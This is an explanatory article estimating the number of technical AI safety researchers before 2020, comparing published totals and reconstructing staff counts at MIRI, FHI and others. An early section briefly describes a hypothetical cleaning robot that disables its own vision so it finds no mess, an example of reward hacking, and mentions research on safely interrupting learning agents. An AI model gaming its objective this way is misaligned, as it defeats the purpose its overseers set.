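# How many people worked on technical AI safety before 2020, by type of organization

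## Who was being counted, and in what units

Technical AI safety is mathematical, conceptual or machine-learning research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field was small before 2020, and its best-known groups were a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); two university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley; and three laboratories, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. Nobody kept an official register of the people in the field, so estimates of their number have to come from staff pages, donors' reviews, surveys and databases that volunteers built later.

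The work varied a good deal. The common reference for machine-learning researchers was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper about accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. It illustrates five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It has to decide what to throw away when people can check its decisions only occasionally (scalable oversight). It should not try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

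MIRI's researchers worked on much more abstract questions. One was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Another was how a program can reason reliably about computations like its own. Both kinds of work belong in a count of technical safety research, though the people doing them had little in common in their training or methods.

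Donors and career advisers wanted the number because they rank causes partly by neglectedness, meaning how few people or how little money a problem receives. They expect diminishing returns because early researchers take the most promising questions, leaving somewhat less for later arrivals to do. Under a common simplification, the value of research grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *N*, so one more researcher adds value in proportion to 1/*N*. An adviser who puts *N* at half its true value would therefore rate an extra researcher twice as highly as they should. In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research, partly because few people or organizations worked on AI risk full time. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), AI Impacts' survey of the field's budgets, was also meant to find approaches that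 the field might be overlooking. Published totals differ widely, partly because they do not count the same things.

### The six organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It is a charity under US tax law and was funded by donations and grants. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists 2017 gifts from people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency. For years MIRI's staff mainly wrote for the public and organized conferences. They turned to full-time technical research only in 2013, with a mathematical programme called Agent Foundations. MIRI says it began a second line of work, with more engineering, in 2017.

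**FHI.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a research group of Oxford University, which closed it in April 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that about 60% of its money up to 2016 came from Oxford's Martin School, and the rest came equally from the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy later became the largest funder. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers from 2011, but they always worked alongside people who studied ethics, forecasting, biological risk or policy.

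**CHAI.** Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, launched CHAI at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million over five years, and Russell already had smaller research grants from funders including the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust. The centre is part of the university and has affiliated professors elsewhere. Much of its research is on value alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they act.

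Demis Hassabis and others started DeepMind in London in 2010 as a for-profit company, and Google bought it in 2014. Its safety researchers studied learning agents. They wrote a paper with FHI on how to interrupt or shut down such an agent without unintended consequences. The Future of Life Institute (2016) welcomed the paper as part of a wider turn to safety in industry.

**Google Brain** was a research team inside Google, with no separate legal status and no outside donors. It was publishing by 2014, and its researchers led the work on *Concrete Problems*. Safety was still a small part of what the team did, as it also worked on translation, robotics, medical imaging and software tools (Dean 2017, *The Google Brain Team*). Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 (Hassabis 2023), so someone listed under "Google DeepMind" in a later database may have worked at either laboratory before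 2020.

The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Its early safety work included contributing to the *Concrete Problems* paper (OpenAI, *Concrete AI safety problems*, 2016).

OpenAI is hard to classify by type of organization. It was formally a nonprofit, like MIRI, until March 2019, when it introduced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that went to the original nonprofit, whose board kept control. Most of the staff now worked for the new company, on capabilities, safety or policy. OpenAI said that day-to-day work would not change.

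A count by legal form would thus show nonprofit safety research shrinking in 2019 and corporate safety research jumping, even though hardly anyone had changed jobs. OpenAI also trained large, expensive systems, and its safety researchers worked among many colleagues with other jobs. They were much more like the safety researchers at DeepMind or Google Brain than the staff of MIRI, so it makes sense to treat all three groups as company teams, even for the years when OpenAI was legally a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation since October 2025, still under the nonprofit's control, so a database that applies today's label to 2017 gets that year's legal form wrong.

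A total for the six covers the main employers but leaves out many smaller projects. AI Impacts found more than 50 organizations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, many of them small academic projects on grants from the Future of Life Institute.

### Four choices behind every count

A *headcount* is the number of people who work on safety research, whatever share of their time they give to it. The number of *full-time equivalents* (FTEs) is the sum of the shares of a full-time week that each person spends on that research, so two half-time researchers count as one FTE.

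Headcount and FTE figures are similar for an organization like MIRI, where research staff had one subject. They can differ widely for a university, where professors also teach and run other projects, or for a company, where a researcher may write one safety paper among several on other topics. Headcounts therefore tend to overstate the work done at universities and companies relative to MIRI. FTE figures correct for this, but they often rest on weak evidence because outsiders seldom know how researchers divide their time. For industry, AI Impacts estimated the share of time spent on safety from conversations with some of the researchers and with people outside the companies.

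A *point-in-time count* is the number of people in post on a given date. A *cumulative count* is the number who have ever held a post, including those who left, so it can only rise. If cumulative counts are added across organizations, anyone who worked at more than one is counted more than once. For example, Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016 as a Google Brain researcher and later worked at OpenAI, so he would be counted twice. AI Impacts also reported that several key researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI.

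Point-in-time counts avoid that error but depend heavily on the date. According to AI Impacts, most of DeepMind's new safety staff in 2016 arrived right at the end of the year, so counts in June and December would have been quite different.

A count may cover only technical work or also include *strategy research*, which is non-technical research on how AI may develop and how institutions should respond. Examples include forecasts of AI progress and studies of regulation or competition between states. The distinction matters most at FHI, which had both kinds of researcher and set up a separate AI governance programme in 2017. It also matters at OpenAI, which had both a policy group and a safety group.

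Researchers also disagreed about which technical work counted as safety. Amodei and colleagues supported research on privacy, security and fairness but treated it as a different class of problem from accidents. Half a year later Dean, writing for the Google Brain team, presented the protection of private training data as an aspect of safety. A count based on a laboratory's own label will include people whom the narrower definition leaves out. AI Impacts counted people by their stated purpose and excluded those who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons.

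Some counts include only researchers, while others add engineers, students, interns or operations staff. Open Philanthropy's discussion of MIRI's plans is unusually clear in separating core researchers, supporting researchers and operations staff. FHI had interns, summer fellows and academic visitors as well as regular staff, and Google Brain had student interns and trainees on a residency programme. CHAI's website, which hosts *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), has separate menu entries for faculty, staff, researchers, research fellows, visiting scholars, affiliates, students and interns, as well as for alumni and former interns. A reader who copies every name from such a site counts people in all roles, including those who have left, possibly without noticing. Leaving out engineers lowers the count more for a laboratory that runs large experiments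 than for a group of mathematicians.

### The same ten people, counted several ways

A hypothetical group shows how much these choices affect the count. Ten people have worked there since it opened, and the count date is 31 December 2018. Each person's share is the fraction of a full-time week they give, or gave, to the group.

| Person | Kind of work | Share | On the count date |
|---|---|---|---|
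| Senior researcher | Technical | 1.0 | In post |
| Junior researcher | Technical | 1.0 | In post |
| Professor | Technical | 0.2 | In post |
| Research engineer | Technical | 0.5 | In post |
| Doctoral student | Technical | 0.5 | In post |
| Policy researcher | Strategy | 1.0 | In post |
| Forecaster | Strategy | 0.5 | In post |
| Office manager | Operations | 1.0 | In post |
| Summer intern | Technical | 1.0 for three months | Left in September 2018 |
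| Former researcher | Technical | 1.0 | Left in 2017 |

Every total below is a correct answer to the question of how big the group is.

| Rule for the count | Working | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who ever worked there | All ten rows | 10 people |
| Everyone in post | Ten less the two who left | 8 people |
| Everyone in post, in FTE | 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 | 5.7 FTE |
| Technical and strategy staff in post | Eight less the office manager | 7 people |
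| Everyone who ever did technical work there | Five in post plus the two who left | 7 people |
| Technical staff in post | Seven less the two strategy staff | 5 people |
| Technical staff in post, in FTE | 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 3.2 FTE |
| Technical researchers only, in post | Five less the engineer and the student | 3 people |
| Technical researchers only, in FTE | 1 + 1 + 0.2 | 2.2 FTE |

The largest figure is about four and a half times the smallest, even though none of them involves a mistake or a guess. The date of the count alone can change the result. A count in July 2018 would have included the intern and put technical work at 4.2 FTE instead of 3.2, although the intern's three months of work come to only a quarter of an FTE over the year.

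The right total depends on its use. For estimating neglectedness, 3.2 FTE is probably the best choice, since it measures the technical work going on at the time, including the part done by the engineer and the student. A donor who wants to know what the group's budget pays for would also need to count the office manager. A historian tracing who passed through the field would want all ten names.

Two counts can also agree by accident. Two of the rules above give a total of seven people, but one total includes the policy researcher and the forecaster, while the other includes the intern and the former researcher instead.

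## Published totals for the whole field

The best-known totals come from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The earliest is from April 2016, when its *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* put total funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines at "well under $10 million a year".

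In a 2017 profile of the problem for the same organization, Robert Wiblin estimated that "fewer than 100 people in the world" were working on how to make AI safe.

This total includes strategy work as well as technical research. The ten organizations that Wiblin considered most significant include AI Impacts, which makes forecasts, and a group at Yale that studied the global politics of AI. It is less clear whether the hundred includes support staff. Wiblin reckoned that around half the staff of a research organization do other essential work, such as accounting or managing events. There may therefore have been fewer than about 50 technical and strategy researchers if the total includes support staff, but there could have been almost twice as many if it doesn't.

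Wiblin attached the same footnote to his claim about the number of people and his claim that the world would spend $9 million on the problem in 2017. Gavin Leech's essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) quotes the claim about people, followed by "Grand total: $9.09m", so the footnote was probably a tally of budgets and not a list of people. The budgets may well have come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the 2017 survey by Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism. That survey also covered both technical and strategy work.

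Wiblin may have estimated the number of people from the $9.09 million budget. Split among 100 people, that is about $91,000 each, which is modest for a salary plus overheads, and company researchers cost a good deal more. The budget would therefore suggest fewer than 100 people. Wiblin may instead have judged the number from conversations, since the profile draws on interviews with people at MIRI, FHI and DeepMind, among others.

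By Wiblin's figures, spending tripled in two years, from $3 million in 2015. The number of people probably grew more slowly. Farquhar warned that high salaries at the company laboratories could make spending grow faster than the field itself, and Wiblin thought there was more money available than researchers to use it.

80,000 Hours was still publishing upper limits in 2019. Leech quotes it as saying that less than $50 million a year went to AI safety "or work specifically targeting global catastrophic biorisks" (worldwide biological disasters). The limit could apply to each field separately or to both combined, so it is a poor basis for a headcount.

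### A hand count and two round numbers

In September 2018 the machine-learning researcher Sören Mindermann counted the field by hand and found 37 researchers with a safety focus, not including those at MIRI, and another 38 people who worked on safety part-time.

This count is much better evidence than a round limit because it separates people who focused on safety from people who gave it part of their time. The part-timers make up about half of the 75 people counted outside MIRI, so the headcount is well above the FTE total. They add about 8 FTE if they gave a fifth of their time on average, or about 19 if they gave half.

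A few months later the news site Vox published an article that put the number of people worldwide working full time on technical AI safety at about 50. The figure probably dates from the end of 2018. The EA Handbook (2020), in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, links to the article at a web address containing the date 21 December 2018. That is only the date of first publication, and news sites do revise their articles. Later writers have sometimes treated the figure as one for 2020, which may be because the handbook listed the article again in November of that year.

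The lowest total, about 30 people in 2017, comes from a 2022 Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd was replying to the suggestion that AI safety already had as many people as it could use. Todd estimated that there were about ten safety groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 people in all, compared with more than 100,000 working on making AI more capable. Todd mentioned the 2017 figure only in passing, when describing how much the field had grown. Todd later said that the thread was off the cuff and had missed the most recent year of growth.

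| Date of the figure | Who gave it | Total | Work covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 80,000 Hours | Well under $10 million a year | Research on risks from superintelligent machines | Money only |
| 2017 | Wiblin | Fewer than 100 people | Technical and strategy | Probably a tally of budgets |
| September 2018 | Mindermann | 37 people, plus MIRI's researchers, plus 38 part-timers | Safety research | Hand count |
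| December 2018 (probably) | Vox | About 50 people, full time | Technical | A journalist's round number |
| 2022, looking back to 2017 | Todd | About 30 people | Safety research, apparently technical | Rough recollection |

### Which totals conflict

Most of the differences in the table come from scope. Let *M* be the number of researchers at MIRI in September 2018. Mindermann's full total is then 75 + *M* people, which is below 100 if *M* is less than 25. Without the 38 part-timers it is 37 + *M*, which matches Vox's 50 if *M* is 13. A single set of researchers could easily produce both "50" and "fewer than 100", depending on whether part-timers are counted.

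However, the fit with Wiblin's limit is tighter than it looks, because Wiblin included strategy researchers. If Mindermann left them out and *M* was 13, the technical headcount was 88, and adding just 11 strategy researchers would bring the total to 99. FHI, the Cambridge centres, AI Impacts and the Yale group could have had that many between them. The figures could still be consistent for either of two reasons. Wiblin was writing a year earlier, when the field was smaller, and may not have meant to count someone who spent one day a week on safety as a whole person. If part-timers spent between a fifth and a half of their time on safety, the same technical workforce comes to about 58 to 69 FTE, which leaves plenty of room for strategy researchers.

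Todd's figure of about 30 technical researchers in 2017 fits under Wiblin's limit for the same year, since Wiblin's total covered more kinds of work. It is harder to reconcile with the estimate of about 50 at the end of 2018, which would mean the number grew by two thirds in one to two years. A small field can grow that fast, especially when companies are hiring, but it is at least as likely that Todd counted more strictly or misremembered. A growth rate calculated from these two figures would mostly reflect the difference between their sources, since one is a recollection and the other comes from an article.

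If the Vox figure described 2020, the full-time technical field would hardly have grown in the two years after Mindermann's count, a puzzle that the earlier date resolves.

Two estimates for 2022 disagree. Todd's thread estimated that there were about 100 researchers. In the same year, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on AI risk, around two thirds of them on technical safety, or about 200. Because both estimates describe the same field at nearly the same time, a difference in scope or a year's growth can explain only part of the gap. Todd's rough method gave a low figure for 2022, so its figure for 2017 may be low as well.

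### Why "fewer than 100" is not an estimate

Wiblin gave the figure to show that the problem was neglected, and contrasted it with the billions of dollars spent on making AI more powerful. That argument would have worked about as well whether the true number was 40 or 90, so he needed only a round upper limit that few people would dispute and had little reason to find a more exact number. His scoring of the problem did not depend on the headcount either. The profile gives AI risk 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, and the note beside that score mentions only "$10m of annual funding".

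Anyone who later writes "about 100 researchers in 2017" is treating an upper limit as an estimate, which can only inflate the number. If there were about 50 full-time technical researchers, the mistake doubles the count, and an adviser using the 1/*N* rule would rate a new recruit at half the proper value. The error would make the field look less neglected, the opposite of what Wiblin was arguing.

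Treating an upper limit as an estimate can also distort the trend in funding. By Wiblin's figures, funding tripled between 2015 and 2017. But a reader who took the 2016 limit of $10 million as an estimate and compared it with the $9 million given for 2017 would think funding had fallen by a tenth. Although the 2016 statement was correct, it doesn't belong on a graph with estimates.

An upper limit also depends on who is counted. Leech argued that academics in areas next to AI safety made a contribution of at least the same order of magnitude as that of the researchers effective altruists had in mind when they called the field neglected. Leech was very confident that the academic contribution was notable, but not about the numbers. A count that included even a fraction of these academics could exceed 100 without contradicting Wiblin, who meant people working on the problem directly.

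The limit is useful for checking high totals. If someone adds up the full-time safety researchers of 2017 and gets 150, they have probably used a wider definition than Wiblin's or counted some people twice. The limit doesn't help them decide whether a total of 40 is right.

### How 80,000 Hours came to show its working

The organization's later figures cover years outside the period, but they are useful because they come with a method. Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) drew on AI Watch, a database of people and organizations in the field, to estimate a total of 300 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. In December 2022 the organization raised the estimate to 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of those people were in technical work.

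Hilton explained the change in January 2023, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. Hilton aimed to estimate full-time equivalents (FTEs), although the published sentence uses the word "people". The estimate included researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety, strategy or governance. It excluded people still building skills for such work, because they did not yet contribute. Hilton also excluded engineers whose systems might help safety researchers but were mainly for another purpose, and people whose work on other AI problems might indirectly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

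Under these rules, Hilton made three estimates. One used the staff numbers in AI Watch, another adapted an estimate by Leech that included many academics, and the third adapted a list of organizations by Stephen McAleese.

| Starting point | Technical safety: mean FTE (90% interval) | Strategy and governance: mean FTE (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
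| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's list, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Hilton combined them with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work this gives

∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312.

The same calculation for strategy and governance gives about 107, bringing the total to roughly 419. Technical work makes up 74% of that total. Both figures are close to the published 400 and three quarters. An ordinary average would have put technical work at 348, because it gives more weight to the one high estimate. To combine the intervals, Hilton assumed that each estimate was approximately lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that cannot be negative and might be several times larger than expected.

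The largest of the three mean estimates for technical work is three times the smallest, even though one person produced all three for the same year using the same rules. Much of the difference comes from how each source treats academics. Hilton also warned that AI Watch might omit some organizations, count some people more than once, or include people who had left the field. A separate estimate of people in supporting roles had a mean of 770 FTE and a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357, which is too wide to be of much use.

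Hilton spent three or four hours on the figure of 300 and about two days on the figure of 400. Hilton thought that more work would not change anyone's decisions, because a field of 400 was still highly neglected. That was a sensible use of a career adviser's time, and it also explains why the organization needed nothing more exact than "fewer than 100" in 2017.

Hilton said that the rise from 300 to 400 came from a better estimate, not from a notable change in the number of researchers. Plotting the two figures together would wrongly suggest that the field grew by a third within months. Technical work would appear to grow by about half, from about 200 (two thirds of 300) to about 300 (three quarters of 400). The number 300 can therefore mean either everyone in the field under the old estimate or only technical researchers under the new one.

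Comparisons with 2017 are even less reliable, because Wiblin's figure is a limit and Todd's is a recollection. The field would have grown fourfold from Wiblin's 100 to the later 400, or tenfold from Todd's 30 technical researchers to the later 300.

One commenter on *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* objected that counting only people who worked "directly" on existential risk leaves out many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from theirs. The commenter also thought that playing up neglectedness would encourage an "us-vs-them" attitude towards other AI researchers. The first objection also applies to counts of the years before 2020 that went by people's stated purpose. Such counts are a reasonable measure of how many people had taken up a particular concern, but they underestimate how much useful research existed.

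In February 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi estimated in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that a few thousand people were focused on the most important risks from advanced AI. Qureshi thought a 2025 total of 1,100, probably from McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, might be too low because it included only organizations that explicitly described themselves as working on AI safety.

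Qureshi presented even the new figure as a sign of neglect, comparing it with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The figure also has a much wider scope than the early totals, since the risks in the article include the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, the seizure of power by small groups and the treatment of digital beings. The increase since 2017 therefore reflects both real growth and a broader definition, and the published totals alone do not show how much comes from each.

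## Counting staff at MIRI, FHI and CHAI

Instead of using a published total, we can count people one organization at a time. MIRI, FHI and CHAI are the easiest to start with because all three named their researchers on their websites or in regular updates. The counts vary in quality. MIRI's is accurate to within one or two people in most years, while CHAI's depends largely on one insider's estimate for 2018. At FHI, only a handful of people worked on technical safety, and most of the staff did other work.

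### From a list of names to a count

The same procedure works for any organization that lists its people.

1. Find a list from close to the end of the year. An annual review or fundraising post is usually better than a team page, because few team pages carry a date. If there is only a team page, use a copy that a web archive saved at the time.
2. Strike out operations staff, board members, advisers and outside associates.
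3. Strike out researchers who work on strategy, policy or risks other than AI.
4. Give each remaining person a share of a full-time week and add up the shares.
5. Add later arrivals and subtract departures until the next dated total. If the two disagree, someone is missing from the list of arrivals or departures.
6. Compare the result with tax filings and grant write-ups.

Job titles cause many of the counting mistakes. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), a research fellow there had a permanent full-time job, while an assistant research fellow had a more junior one with a fixed term of one or two years. MIRI also helped to run a programme for "summer fellows", which had 30 places in 2018 and lasted two and a half weeks. Counting those fellows as staff would roughly triple the size of that year's research team, but their combined time on the programme was only 75 weeks, less than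 a year and a half of one person's time.

The title "research associate" is just as misleading, because some associates had their main job elsewhere. Two of MIRI's associates were Stuart Armstrong, who worked at FHI, and Ramana Kumar, who worked at DeepMind. Jan Leike was an FHI associate and was also working at DeepMind when FHI (2017) published its second-quarter update. The simplest way to avoid counting such people twice is to count them only where they had their main job.

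Counting board members takes more care because some are also researchers. According to MIRI's 2018 tax return, two directors worked one hour a week and a third worked ten, so none of the three should be counted as researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also a director, should be counted because he worked there full time.

Grant write-ups describe the staff an organization planned to have, which may differ from its actual staff. For example, MIRI won $75,000 for a project with Stuart Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, but cancelled it because it could not fill the post in time. A count based on the grant would include a researcher who was never hired.

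The tables below give a confidence level for each range. High confidence means about a 90% chance that someone with full access to the staff records would get a number inside the range. Medium means about 70%, and low means about 50%. The confidence levels are judgements, and so are the ranges where the sources give no exact total.

### MIRI: from three researchers to nineteen

At the end of 2014, MIRI had three researchers: Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined during 2015. Soares moved to a non-research role that year, leaving six researchers at the end of 2015. Ryan Carey became the seventh when he joined as an assistant research fellow in September 2016.

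This count agrees with AI Impacts, which found seven research fellows at MIRI at the end of 2016 and described it as the largest technical research group in the field. MIRI gave the same number in March 2017. The count for these early years is very reliable because every person in it is identified by name.

The 2017 team is harder to count because people left as well as joined. In April, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced that it had hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) added Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. These six hires would have taken the team from seven to 13, but the researchers who had worked on MIRI's machine-learning agenda moved on to other projects during the year, and MIRI did not name them or say how many there were. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) said only that turnover had left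 it with fewer net additions than it had budgeted for.

In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it was "up eight research staff" since the end of 2017, and that a ninth would start in February 2020 and bring the team to 20. The team therefore had 19 people at the end of 2019 and 11 at the end of 2017. At least two people must have left in 2017, and more if MIRI hired anyone it did not announce.

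Part of the rise from seven to 11 may come from a change in who was counted. The seven were research fellows and assistant fellows, whereas "research staff" also included software engineers, whom MIRI began to hire in 2017. Liptrap and Tarleton were both engineers, so the figure without them is nine. In 2017 Soares handed much of his management work to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, to make more time for research. If MIRI then started to count Soares as research staff again, one of the four additional people already worked there.

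MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) names three new research staff for 2018, Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett, bringing the total from 11 to 14. It does not list Buck Shlegeris, whom MIRI (2018) had introduced in a summer update as a new hire alongside Weinstein-Raun. He may have started before the end of 2017, in which case he is already counted among the 11. If he started in 2018 and MIRI left him off the later list, the total was 15.

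People can start work months before or after their hiring is announced. MIRI announced Kmett's arrival on 28 November 2018 but paid him $221,795 that year, slightly more than half of his 2019 pay. Unless he received a large signing payment, he had probably been on the payroll since about mid-2018.

Just before that announcement, MIRI (2018) reported in its 2018 fundraiser that it had grown by two research staff since the previous December. That would bring the total to 13 people, and perhaps 12 in September, when Mindermann counted the rest of the field by hand. Either number is close enough to the 13 needed to reconcile that count with Vox's figure of about 50.

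MIRI's research team grew by five more people in 2019. The fundraiser at the end of that year names three of them: Evan Hubinger, Jeremy Schlatter and Rafe Kennedy. The other two could be Scott Worley and Blake Jones, well-paid employees who appear in the tax return for 2020, although the return does not describe their work. One member of the team was on a six-month trial, and excluding that person leaves 18.

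MIRI had seven researchers at the end of 2016 and announced six named hires in 2017, four in 2018 (counting Shlegeris) and three in 2019. Adding these gives 17 researchers for 2018, which is three too many, and 20 for 2019, which is one too many. The 2019 total is close by luck, because by then MIRI's unannounced hires roughly offset its unannounced departures.

| Year-end | Best estimate, people | Range, people | Approximate FTE | Confidence | Main evidence |
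|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 to 3 | High | All named |
| 2015 | 6 | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 | High | All named; seven with Soares |
| 2016 | 7 | 7 to 8 | 6 to 7 | High | Names, and AI Impacts' figure |
| 2017 | 11 | 10 to 12 | 9 to 11 | Medium | Worked back from 2019 |
| 2018 | 14 | 13 to 15 | 12 to 14 | Medium | 2017 figure plus three |
| 2019 | 19 | 18 to 19 | 16 to 19 | High | MIRI's own total |

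The FTE figures are a little lower than the headcounts because some researchers also had other duties. In 2016 Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky would divide their time between research and expository writing. Shlegeris and Kmett helped with recruiting. If each of these four spent half their time on research in 2018, the 14 people come to 12 FTE. That is probably too low, since much of a researcher's writing is part of the research.

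The table excludes interns. MIRI had nine in 2018, who stayed for about two and a half months on average, for a total of 22.5 months of work, or about 1.9 FTE over the year. Six were there from June to August and the other three came later, so including interns in a July count would have added six people to a group of only about a dozen permanent researchers.

### What MIRI's tax returns can and cannot confirm

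Most US charities have to file Form 990, a public yearly tax return. A copy of MIRI's 2018 return, in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists 26 employees. This is nearly twice the estimate of 14 researchers, but it counts everyone who was on the payroll at any time in the calendar year, including office staff, people who left partway through the year and any paid interns.

MIRI had at least five people in operations that year, including Bourgon. A sixth, Jimmy Rintjema, lived in Canada and was officially a contractor, although MIRI considered him full-time staff. The first five and the 14 researchers make 19 employees, which leaves seven employees to account for. MIRI had nine interns, so probably either some interns were not on the payroll or some researchers were contractors too.

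The return is consistent with 14 researchers, but almost as consistent with 12 or 16. It is more useful for ruling out high figures. Subtracting the operations staff from the 26 employees leaves at most about 21, even including every intern and everyone who left during the year, so a count of 30 researchers at MIRI in 2018 would be too high.

Wages are an imperfect check on MIRI's research headcount. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects data from the same tax returns, lists MIRI's non-executive wages as $641,934 in 2016 and $2,795,034 in 2019. Wages grew about 4.4 times, while the research team grew only 2.7 times, from seven people to 19. Scaling the 2016 team by wage growth would have given about 30 researchers in 2019.

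Higher salaries explain much of the gap. In 2018 MIRI gave raises to staff it had been paying well below market rates, and it was competing with technology companies for engineers. Kmett alone earned $428,513 in 2019, about 15% of the wage bill. MIRI was also hiring operations staff, whose pay is included in the wage bill. The wage data support the estimates' general pattern of slower growth up to 2017 and faster growth afterwards, but they are too imprecise to distinguish 13 researchers from 15 in a given year.

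### Why MIRI's author lists are no guide to its size

Publications cannot be used to count MIRI's staff after November 2018, when Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that the organization's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

Soares mainly worried that a better theory of how to build controllable AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which ideas would. He reported that researchers had been avoiding some lines of thought for this reason and could think more freely in closed meetings. He also believed that writing for outsiders took up attention, and that half-finished ideas would be of little use to them. He expected the policy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce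 feedback from other scientists.

The policy applied to results and not to the names of staff, so MIRI's updates are still a good source for 2019. Its papers are a poor one, and had become unreliable well before the announcement, because MIRI had been keeping more and more of its results private since early 2017. The secrecy also affected some staff much more than others, since engineers mostly worked on the new projects, whose technical details MIRI had no plans to share, while some of the mathematicians continued to publish.

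MIRI's review of 2018 credits 12 people with the research results it lists. Only four of them, Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen, were on the research staff. The other eight were two interns, a contractor who had also been an intern, two research associates and three outside collaborators. None of the engineers MIRI had hired since 2017 is among the 12.

Counting these authors would therefore give 12, close to the 14 people who worked at MIRI, but would include fewer than a third of those 14. The count would also change with the number of outside collaborators that year, even if MIRI's staff stayed the same.

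Counting staff from author lists could give the wrong number even when MIRI published freely. Its review of 2016 and FHI's *Future of Humanity Institute Annual Review 2016* both report the same two conference papers, one on interrupting learning agents and the other on a problem in game theory. Together, the papers had five authors. Taylor and Fallenstein worked at MIRI, Armstrong worked at FHI, and Laurent Orseau worked at DeepMind. Leike had also moved to DeepMind by March 2017. Assigning all five to each organization that reported the papers would count five researchers at MIRI and another five at FHI.

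### FHI: a few technical researchers on a larger staff

Almost all of MIRI's non-operations staff were technical researchers, but most of FHI's were not. According to AI Impacts, FHI in 2014 worked mainly on "macrostrategy", the question of which large-scale choices matter most for humanity's long-term future, and did only limited technical research.

Excluding whole groups from FHI's staff list removes some of the people who didn't work on technical AI safety. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was part of FHI in 2018 and had a core team of five full-time researchers, according to its head of operations, Markus Anderljung, in his announcement of the *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report*. The count leaves out all five, along with Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who were writing about the cost-effectiveness of work on biological risks in 2017.

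Other cases depend on what a person mainly did, because judging by a single paper could easily put someone in the wrong group. According to an FHI update, Miles Brundage co-authored a review of reinforcement learning, a technical subject, but he was also finishing a report on preventing the misuse of AI and giving career advice on AI policy. He was mainly a policy researcher and should be removed from the list. Owain Evans was mainly a technical researcher, though he also co-wrote a well-known survey of when experts expected AI to outperform humans, which GovAI listed among its own publications.

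Because so many people would have to be excluded from FHI's staff total, it is safer to count only the technical researchers it named. The minimum for 2017 is two: Armstrong, who worked on interruptible agents and inferring human preferences, and Evans, who worked on preventing catastrophes during a learning agent's training.

Three interns, Girish Sastry, William Saunders and Neal Jean, helped Evans with research and engineering in the second quarter of 2017. They brought the technical group from two permanent members to five people. If each stayed for three months, they added only three quarters of an FTE over the year. But counting each of them as a staff member would make it look as if FHI lost more than half its technical staff when they left.

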